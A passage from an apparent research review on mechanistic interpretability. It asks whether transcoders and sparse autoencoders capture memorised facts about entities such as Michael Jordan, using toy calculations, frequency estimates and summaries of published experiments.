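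Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. The four summed vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, with the real players at opposite ends of one diagonal and the invented names at opposite ends of the other. A latent divides the space with one flat cut. Because the diagonals cross, no flat cut can put both real players on one side and both invented names on the other.

Suppose, for example, that the encoder gets 1 from "Michael", 4 from "Tim", 5 from "Jordan" and 3 from "Duncan", and that the bias is −5:

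| Name | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 2 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 3 − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 | 4 |

The latent fires for both players, but it fires most strongly for Tim Jordan. Lowering the bias far enough to stop it firing for Tim Jordan would first stop it firing for both players. Other weights could make the latent wrongly fire for Michael Duncan instead, but they can't remove the error.

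The number of mistakes grows with the number of players. If a latent fires for 100 basketball players who share no first names or surnames, it must also fire for at least 4,950 wrong names. Pairing each player's first name with every other player's surname gives 9,900 wrong names. Each pair of players accounts for two of these, and the latent must fire for at least one of the two.

Names like Michael, Jordan and Johnson belong to many people, most of whom don't play basketball, so a latent can't reliably identify players by surname alone. It could if every player had a surname that nobody else had. A transcoder's mistake on a name doesn't add to its training loss if that name never appears in the training text.

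### Thresholds, competition and normalisation

The example uses a ReLU, but many transcoders use a different activation function. The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained use JumpReLU, which passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise gives zero. The same conclusion holds for JumpReLU, because the argument about the neuron already included a threshold.

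TopK selection does offer a way out. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, use the form

$$f(x) = W_2\, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. A latent then has to beat other latents instead of a fixed threshold, and the competition can differ from name to name. Here is an invented case with $k = 1$:

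| Name | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 2 | −2 | B |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | −2 | 2 | C |

Every column satisfies the equation, yet latent A is active only for the two real players, so its decoder could write "basketball". But A would be active for every other name unless another latent displaced it. B and C each detect one wrong name, and wrong names far outnumber players, so this solution is even longer than a list of the players.

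The term $W_{\text{skip}}\, x$, which Paulo and colleagues call a skip connection, lets the transcoder reproduce the linear part of the layer's computation. It made their transcoders more accurate without making the latents harder to interpret. But it can't help with the four names, because a linear map's outputs for the two real players have the same sum as its outputs for the two invented ones.

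Normalisation also changes the condition for firing. Models usually rescale the vector before an MLP layer reads it. If they divide $x$ by its length $\|x\|$, a latent with threshold $\theta$ fires when

$$w \cdot x > (\theta - b)\,\|x\|$$

so longer vectors have to clear a higher bar. When $\theta = b$, the length drops out and the constraint holds exactly. Otherwise, a latent could in principle fire for both players and neither invented name if the invented names had longer vectors. There would be little room for this if all the name parts had similar lengths and were nearly perpendicular, since the four sums would then be about equally long. But trained networks can make their vectors differ in length, and in the public challenge to write weights by hand, normalisation noticeably increased how many pairs a model without an MLP could learn.

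The neurons that a transcoder replaces may have more freedom than its latents. Pythia's neurons obey the constraint on summed names, but those of most current models have a gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of a gated neuron as $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different linear functions of the input. Each obeys the constraint, but their product need not. With a ReLU as the gate and invented numbers:

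| Name | $g$ | $u$ | ReLU($g$) × $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 3 | −1 | −3 |

This single neuron is positive for both players but not for either invented name. It couldn't do this for thousands of players, because it has only one extra cut. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that strongly active neurons mostly respond to a single direction, as a latent does. That direction is roughly the sum or the difference of the neuron's two input vectors. Even so, an ordinary transcoder may need several latents to copy one gated neuron.

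### Later layers and stronger encoders

The equation holds only while the name is a plain sum. Once earlier MLP layers have processed it, there is a remainder

$$\delta = x(\text{Michael Jordan}) + x(\text{Tim Duncan}) - x(\text{Michael Duncan}) - x(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

and the two sides of the constraint differ by $w \cdot \delta$. If this is positive, a latent may be able to fire for both players and neither invented name. Pythia's residual stream gradually loses part of its linear structure between layers 2 and 6, so the constraint weakens over the same layers where the sport becomes readable.

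In a later layer, a single latent can stand for "plays basketball", because earlier layers have already written the sport into the residual stream, where the latent can read it for both Jordan and Duncan. An SAE on the residual stream can have such a latent for the same reason. But these latents only read the result of the lookup. A transcoder meant to explain the lookup itself still needs other latents, in earlier layers, to map names to sports.

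A more powerful encoder would also remove the constraint. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with one that runs for several steps:

$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\left(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\right)$$

At each step, the matrix $S$ lets the latents active at the previous step raise or lower the others. A latent for Tim Jordan could then switch off the basketball latent. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that ordinary SAE encoders can't recover the best sparse description in some settings where it is recoverable. In its experiments on GPT-2, features from an encoder with an MLP scored higher on interpretability than SAE features.

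Both papers are about SAEs, but the usual objection to strong encoders is more serious for a transcoder. Researchers have kept encoders simple partly because a powerful one might extract features that the model doesn't use. An encoder with its own hidden layer could memorise which names belong to basketball players. The transcoder would then have a "plays basketball" latent, but the lookup table would be inside the encoder, where it would be no easier to interpret than in the original MLP.

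### Cancelling mistakes, or listing names

An ordinary encoder can get the right answer from summed names in two ways. One is to use several units whose errors cancel. In the first example, the latent's activation for Tim Jordan was 4. A second latent that fires only for "Tim" and "Jordan" together could also reach 4 and write the same vector with the opposite sign, so that their outputs sum to zero.

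Dense storage schemes do something similar with many neurons, but transcoder training discourages it. Under the sparsity penalty that Dunefsky and colleagues use, and with output vectors of length 1, the two latents for Tim Jordan add $8\lambda$ to the loss and contribute nothing to the output. Under TopK they would take up two of the $k$ places. The Gemma 3 transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison average between 41 and 154 active latents per token, and these have to reproduce the layer's whole output at that token, which leaves few to cancel the errors of others. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, by contrast, at least 400 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were typically active.

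The other solution is one latent per entity. Give a latent the encoder $w = m + j$, where $m$ and $j$ are the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan", and a bias of −1. If the name parts are perpendicular and have length 1, this latent computes the same AND as the ReLU neuron for Michael Jordan, and fires only for him. The constraint holds, since 1 − 1 = 0 + 0. Its decoder can write everything the layer supplies about him:

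$$d = d_{\text{basketball}} + d_{\text{Chicago Bulls}} + d_{\text{North Carolina}} + \dots$$

This is accurate and easy to read, and only one latent has to be active. Ameisen and colleagues found such a latent, which responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", as early as layer 1 of their 18-layer model.

Transcoders also seem to learn such latents for ordinary phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the latent or neuron that best detected each one. Half of the test passages contained the phrase and half contained only one of its words, so a good detector had to compute something close to an AND. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder latents, and for none with neurons.

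In layer 0, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for the best latent, but eight neurons together reached 0.991. So one transcoder latent captured information that the model spreads over several neurons.

How often a transcoder has a latent that matches a phrase depends on how researchers train it. On Qwen 3 4B, one TopK transcoder had a matching latent for only 2.6% of phrases, while a variant trained to work at several widths at once had one for 21.7%. All the phrases occurred at least 3,000 times in a sample of a billion tokens, so this experiment gives little evidence about names that occur only a few times.

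### How long is the list?

A latent for a rare name takes as many weights as a latent for Michael Jordan. Each latent takes 5,120 weights in Pythia, so one latent for each of 10 million entities would take about 51 billion weights for a single layer, while the whole model has 2.8 billion parameters.

A shorter list could still cover most mentions, because a few entities are far more common than the rest. As an illustration, suppose that there are 10 million entities and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a rough regularity in language under which the $r$-th most common item is $1/r$ times as frequent as the most common one. If 100,000 latents go to the most common entities, their share of all mentions is

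$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{100{,}000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10{,}000{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{12.09}{16.70} \approx 72\%$$

although they cover only 1% of the entities. Each tenfold increase in latents adds about 14 percentage points:

| Entity latents | Share of entities | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 86% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

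A transcoder could therefore score well on average text and still have no latent for 99% of the entities. Evaluating it on random mentions would give a very different result from evaluating it on random entities.

These numbers are not measurements, and they depend heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. If the frequency of the $r$-th entity were proportional to $r^{-0.7}$ instead of $r^{-1}$, the same 100,000 latents would cover only about 25% of mentions.

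The transcoder still has to produce an output for the remaining entities. Latents that many names share can supply part of it. For instance, a latent that responds to a surname could write whatever is typical of people with that surname. The transcoder can only add these contributions together, so the result will often be wrong for a particular person. Anything wrong or missing becomes part of the error term.

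### Do real dictionaries follow frequency?

The main evidence on frequency comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. To test whether a concept had its own latent, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe what each responded to. A human rater then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

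They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept's name appeared in text, the more likely it was to have a latent, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

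This suggests that the Zipf illustration was generous in reserving all 100,000 latents for entities. Suppose instead that one token in 50 completes an entity's name. The $r$-th most common entity then accounts for one token in about $835r$, so an SAE with 100,000 live latents would cover roughly the 120 most common entities. With 12 million, it would cover about 14,000, which account for 61% of mentions. The figure of one in 50 is invented, but some of the latents must represent grammar, code and everything else.

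Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest SAE, although Sonnet could list them all. An SAE may still capture something that has no latent of its own, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This works because an SAE describes a vector after the model has looked up such properties, whereas a transcoder at an early layer has to produce them from the name.

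The study measured SAEs rather than transcoders, and mostly tested single words. The model and the SAE were trained on very similar data, so the results don't show which dataset's frequencies matter.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model that predicts the same order. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, and the SAE minimises

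$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. If a feature is either present or absent, the loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents bring no gain. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features.

Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering such a feature with more and more latents. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single common feature absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. When they also let the feature vary in strength, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. They don't know whether continuous features absorb large numbers of latents in real models. If they do, the list of entities would be even shorter than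 the frequency calculation suggests.

The newer evidence is more limited. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs on labelled bird photographs and describes one failure for a rare concept: none of the four images retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with them. The paper attributes this to the small number of examples. It also found that matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs, because a larger dictionary contains more latents that fit a concept by chance. Some of the apparent gain from a larger dictionary can therefore come from searching through more latents.

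Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are another reason to doubt that widening a transcoder just adds latents for progressively rarer entities. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the latents that had similar encoder and decoder directions in both. Going from about 32,000 latents to about a million raised the count only from 9,800 to 22,000. If both transcoders had learned the same features in order of frequency, far more latents should have matched. The count may miss some matches, though, because two latents can fire on the same name with rather different weights, and many latents in these transcoders kept part of their random starting direction.

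### Lookup latents for addition

The constraint also produces lookup-like latents for tasks that follow a rule. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Early latents represented the last digits of the two numbers and their approximate sizes. One path combined the last digits through latents labelled "_6 + _9", which fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These fed latents for sums ending in 5. Another path estimated the size of the sum, and the two paths together gave 95.

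A latent for "the sum ends in 5" can't be computed directly from the two digits. It would have to fire for 6 + 9 and for 2 + 3, and therefore also for at least one of 6 + 3 and 2 + 9, whose sums end in 9 and 1. So an intermediate step is needed between the digits and the last digit of their sum, just as one is needed between the parts of a name and "plays basketball".

The "_6 + _9" latents correspond to something that affects the model's answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed their contribution, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a final 6 with a final 9. The same latents can serve all 200, so they aren't entries in a table of memorised sums. There are only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, however many sums the model can do, whereas a list of athletes grows with every new player.

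*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a more compact mechanism in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in layer 18 account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. With every other neuron in the layer set to zero, the model still got 86% of sums right, compared with 95% normally. Nearly all the neurons in that layer that mattered for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28, which suggests a shared procedure. Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined three transcoders for Llama and found that the latents with strong effects on addition closely matched these neurons. Removing those latents' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders can therefore represent addition in forms other than lookup latents.

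*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a later Anthropic update by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, proposes replacing latents with small linear maps. They consider the lookup description of addition accurate in a sense but very inefficient, and think it misses the geometric structure that models use to represent numbers. They think capturing all of a model's computation with lookups would probably take an astronomical number of latents.

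A lookup-like latent is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. A latent for "Michael Jordan" could appear because the model stores facts about him individually, or because a sparse layer with a simple encoder has no more efficient way to combine two tokens. Evidence for memorisation has to come from the task and the model itself, such as the fact that knowing other athletes' sports doesn't help predict Jordan's.

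## What do sparse dictionaries show when a model recalls a fact about an entity?

After the athlete project, Nanda recommended transcoders as one alternative. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on nearly the same prompt. They gave an 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. They then built an attribution graph of the latents that contributed to the answer.

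### The Michael Jordan graph

Two main paths in the graph lead to "basketball". One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and passes through latents that favour naming a sport, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and passes through latents related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". So the wording of the prompt leads the model to name a sport, and the name determines which one. Some latents also affect the answer directly, because attention heads copy their output to the end of the prompt. This agrees with the athlete study, in which attention heads read the sport from the last token of the name.

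To get this simple picture, Ameisen and colleagues sorted the latents by hand into groups that played a similar part on this prompt. The group for the name is a mixture of:

- latents that respond to "Michael"
- a latent for the pair "Michael Jordan", in layer 1, which is the first layer of this model with an MLP
- latents for other celebrities
- latents that respond to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy"

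The CLT's information about Jordan seems to come from several kinds of latent, some of which are also used for other people or other words, whereas a single table entry would need only the pair latent. The researchers describe the mechanisms at this token as complex and note that Google DeepMind had observed the same in Pythia.

They then suppressed whole groups of latents in the original model, while keeping its attention patterns fixed. Suppressing either the name group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the score of "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups are on parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball latents in between also had a large effect on the answer. In such experiments, they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The results are good evidence that the groups matter, but they tell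 us little about individual latents, such as whether the pair latent contributes more than the "synergy" latent.

### From the name to the sport

The graph shows how the model uses Jordan's sport once the vector at "Jordan" contains it, but shows much less about how the model got the sport from the name. The link from the pair latent to a basketball latent is a single number, so, like an entry in a lookup table, it shows only that one leads to the other. If the fact is purely memorised, there may be no interpretable steps in between. But in Pythia the lookup took several layers that depended on one another's outputs, and a CLT can hide such dependence because one latent can write to every later layer.

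Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced all of these to latents in layer 1. They also observed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model also builds up "Denmark" gradually, the CLT's shorter account is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

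Graphs can be more informative when a question combines two facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to favour "Austin". The model also seemed to use a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

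A person can therefore find the intermediate answer, Texas, in the model and change it. But the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin are both memorised facts, and each appears in the graph as links between groups of latents. The dictionary separates the two facts but doesn't explain how the model retrieves either one.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the examples they present are cases where their method worked. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't give a separate figure for factual prompts.

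### What the match rate measures

The largest CLT, with 10 million latents, matched the 18-layer model's next token about half the time when run without the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues drew the test prompts at random from an open dataset and kept those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial tokens. The model's 65% confidence on the Michael Jordan prompt falls within this range.

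The test mixes facts with grammar, set phrases and everything else that determines the next word, and there is no separate rate for factual prompts, so we can't infer that the CLT contains half of the model's facts. Errors that compound across layers can cause a mismatch even when the CLT contains the fact, and the CLT can also match the model without containing it. For example, a CLT that had lost all information about Jordan could still pick "basketball" because the prompt asks for a sport and basketball is a common one.

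The Michael Jordan graph includes the error terms, so the 65% probability it gives "basketball" doesn't depend on how good the CLT is. The evidence that the CLT captured part of the fact comes from the latents on the path and from the suppression experiments.

Reconstruction error isn't a good substitute for the match rate. The CLT for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7% with 235. But some of that error, and some of what a transcoder reconstructs correctly, may not affect the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with the model's own MLP layers, keeping only the most active neurons at each token. After they added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original with the neurons than with the transcoders, even though the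 neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly on the model's predictions, but it still indicates that a dictionary's average error doesn't reliably show what it has lost.

### City facts in rebuilt activations

Researchers have tested SAEs on specific facts more directly than they have tested transcoders. An early example is Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They selected 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small could give after five worked examples. They then replaced the residual stream at the city's name with an SAE's reconstruction of it and measured how many answers were still correct. They did this on two sets of prompts, one from an experiment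 on countries and one from an experiment on continents:

| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% and 95% | 88% and 90% |
| Bloom | 56% and 47% | 77% and 86% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve the model's output | 67% and 35% | 83% and 61% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve later layers as well | 1% and 0% | 84% and 76% |

Every SAE lost some knowledge, but some lost far more than others. At layer 1, the two Apollo SAEs had similar reconstruction errors on the first set of prompts (2,245 and 2,130), yet one preserved 67% of the answers and the other 1%. So even on a narrow set of facts, reconstruction error didn't predict how many answers an SAE would preserve.

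Such losses may occur because the SAE has no latents for a city's properties, or because its reconstruction is so unlike a normal vector that later layers can't process it properly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested a small, old model and SAEs from 2024, the best of which lost little. Cities with single-token names avoid the hardest part of the athlete problem, because the model doesn't have to combine a first name with a surname.

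### Changing one attribute of an entity

A dictionary might preserve a model's information about Paris without separating one fact from another. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. For example, an intervention might change the country a model gives for Paris to Japan, while the language it gives remains French.

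Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the test to SAEs. They encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then decode the altered latents, put the result back into the residual stream and let the model complete the sentence. The final score is

$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

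where "cause" measures how well the chosen attribute changes and "isolation" measures how well the others stay the same. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, or 0.5 overall. Turning Paris into Tokyo completely would score 1 and 0, which also averages 0.5. Only scores well above 0.5 are evidence that the dictionary separates the attributes.

Chaudhary and Geiger used a version of this test on the same 40 cities, trying to change a city's country without changing its continent, and vice versa. On a scale of 0 to 100, the OpenAI SAE scored 70 to 73 at the two layers in the table, and the other SAEs scored 39 to 64. Selecting dimensions of the residual stream directly, without an SAE, scored 71 to 73. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to find the directions that carry each attribute, scored 94 to 96. The model therefore represented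 country and continent in separate directions, but the SAEs' latents didn't match them.

*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark with newer models and SAEs, also found that SAE latents were no better than the model's own dimensions for locating the variables a model uses, and that DAS worked best. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to find a chosen attribute, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. Still, these results don't support the idea that an SAE automatically divides an entity into its attributes.

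Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that design affected performance on the RAVEL test, with Matryoshka SAEs doing best. These contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages some latents to stay general. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures of accuracy and sparsity.

A likely reason for their advantage is feature absorption. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an SAE can activate one fewer latent by learning one latent for pigs and another for mammals *except* pigs. Similarly, an SAE's latent for Michael Jordan could also write "plays basketball", leaving the general latent for basketball players inactive. A researcher who used the general latent to find basketball players would then miss Jordan.

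Other results on RAVEL show how little ordinary SAEs achieve. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text, reached a cause score of 0.6, roughly double that of other SAEs at similar sparsity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the overall score stayed within about half a percentage point of 0.5, the score for doing nothing, when the training data increased a hundredfold. However, these SAEs had more than 1,000 active latents per token, far above the usual range of 20 to 200, so they hardly count as sparse.

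A high score would also have limits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can alter the model's answer even if many other latents also carry the attribute. The standard RAVEL data are specific to Gemma-2-2B, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), so the scores may not generalise to other models. The test also starts from a vector that already contains the attributes, at least in the middle layers that Karvonen and colleagues used for their own SAEs, so it measures how well a dictionary describes the result of a lookup.

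### Latents for known and unknown entities

The clearest success of SAEs in this area is a more general property, whether the model recognises an entity at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE latent $j$ at the last token of the name, they computed

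$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of entities on which the latent is active. To find general latents, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity and looked for the highest of these.

One of the latents is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The best latents were in the middle layers, and scores in the smaller model levelled off around layer 9. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the latents for unknown entities were more active and those for known entities less active, as expected.

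These latents also affected how the chat version of the model behaved. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse to answer nearly every question, even about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity latent made it invent an answer about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The experiments used random latents as a control. The interventions were strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. The unknown-entity latents reduced attention to the entity in the later heads that normally extract its attributes.

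Such a latent represents a macrofeature because it works for players, films and cities. This is consistent with the argument that pure lookup has no useful macrofeatures before the answer, since a model can only recognise a name after processing the name's parts together. The latent contains no facts about the entity: Wilson Brown has no birthplace to recall, yet activating the "known" latent made the model supply one.

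Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known entities suppress latents for "can't answer". An ordinary attribution graph leaves out the suppressed latents because it displays only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". Part of a model's response to a famous name can therefore be missing from its graph even if the error terms are small.

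### How much of a fact is in the error term?

No published work appears to compare error terms between factual and other prompts, or between rare and famous entities. No one seems to have applied transcoders to the athlete circuit either. These experiments would directly test whether a transcoder represents memorised facts or leaves them out.

The closest evidence uses two scores that Ameisen and colleagues developed for attribution graphs. They first make all edge weights positive and scale the edges entering each node to sum to 1. Every path backwards from the answer ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that comes from paths ending at tokens. The more lenient completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their importance.

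The completeness and replacement scores can differ a lot. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step of a three-step path, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. On one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT, and 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured both scores before and after changing a single fact in Gemma-2-2B. They altered the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 using MEMIT, a successor to the editing method of Meng and colleagues. One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs of the edited model using a CLT with about 426,000 latents, which other researchers had trained on the original model.

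Across 20 edits, the replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, to 0.47, while the completeness score fell by about 0.06, to 0.85. Neither score changed much on prompts with the same question about other subjects. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorb what the CLT can't represent, but note that they infer this from two overall scores. With ten edited facts in the same model, the replacement score fell to 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 with up to 1,000 edited facts.

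These figures imply a replacement score of roughly 0.77 before the edit. Error nodes would then account for nearly a quarter of the influence on the answer, even for facts the model had learned in the usual way. The score covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't measure how much of the error comes from looking up the entity. Without a score for ordinary text from the same CLT, it's also impossible to tell whether a quarter is unusually high.

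The Eiffel Tower edit gives some idea of what the CLT can and can't capture. After the edit, a latent in layer 17 that promotes "Italy" became active at the last token of the tower's name, so the CLT captured the result of the new fact. In the edited layers, though, some of the latents that changed most had no interpretable pattern and reappeared in many unrelated edits. One of them, in layer 7, was among the top latents in 12 of 25 edits. Friedman and Song suspect that these latents respond to the editing method rather than to the particular fact.

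An edited fact is an imperfect substitute for an obscure one. The CLT wasn't trained on the edited model, whereas its training data could have included an obscure fact stored in the original model. MEMIT may also store facts differently from ordinary training. The drop in the replacement score shows what can happen when a CLT has no latents for a fact, but it may be larger than the drop for facts learned in ordinary training.

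Friedman and Song also tried training the CLT further on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text, but this hardly improved the scores. Training stopped at the first check every time, because one changed fact had almost no effect on average text and the CLT already met the target. An obscure entity also has little effect on the average in ordinary transcoder training, as the frequency calculation showed.

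This matters because models seem to encode many facts about obscure entities that a dictionary could miss. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models encode rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, with a gap of about 5 percentage points. The main difference was that models had more trouble recalling the rare ones. This evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't involve sparse dictionaries.

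The missing measurement seems feasible. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) already uses the influence of error nodes, among other properties of a graph, to predict whether a step in arithmetic or Boolean reasoning is correct. For the athletes, one could train transcoders on Pythia's MLPs 2 to 6 and take the direction $w$ that Google DeepMind's linear classifier uses to distinguish a player's sport from the other two. At the last token of the name $x$, the share of the sport signal that the transcoders lose would be

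$$\frac{\sum_{l=2}^{6} w \cdot e^{(l)}(x)}{\sum_{l=2}^{6} w \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x)}$$

where $e^{(l)}$ is the error term at layer $l$. A value near 0 would mean that the latents supply the sport, and a value near 1 that the error terms do. Comparing famous players with obscure ones would then test the prediction about frequency. The total size of the error can't answer this question. If the sport made up 2% of a layer's output, a transcoder with an overall error of 11.5% could reproduce almost all of the sport or none of it.

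## Does a latent for one memorised item reflect the model's own mechanism?

Even if the error terms carried no information about a player's sport, the transcoder might compute the sport differently from the original layers. A latent for "Michael Jordan" could correspond to something in the model, or it could be a shortcut that the transcoder learned because the name is common. Both give the right output on ordinary text, so to tell them apart, researchers have used small models whose workings they know, and have compared the latents of real transcoders with the neurons they replace.

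### A latent for something the layer never memorised

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, describes a transcoder that memorised an item its layer had not. The layer computes the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learned almost exactly the same solution, with one latent for each input's positive values and one for its negative values.

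Olah then added a special data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and repeated it so often that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new latent, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This latent detects $p$ and writes $p$. The latents for the three inputs involved also shifted and no longer responded to $p$. But the layer itself processes $p$ like any other input.

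With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent's activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes the right answer. Its activation is also 1 on the input (3, 0, 0, …), so it adds 1 to each of the first three outputs, although the layer's second and third outputs are zero. This error never appears on the training data, because no input there has an entry above 1.

Olah measured memorisation by how much of $p$ a latent $f$ writes beyond its largest effect on any one of the three outputs:

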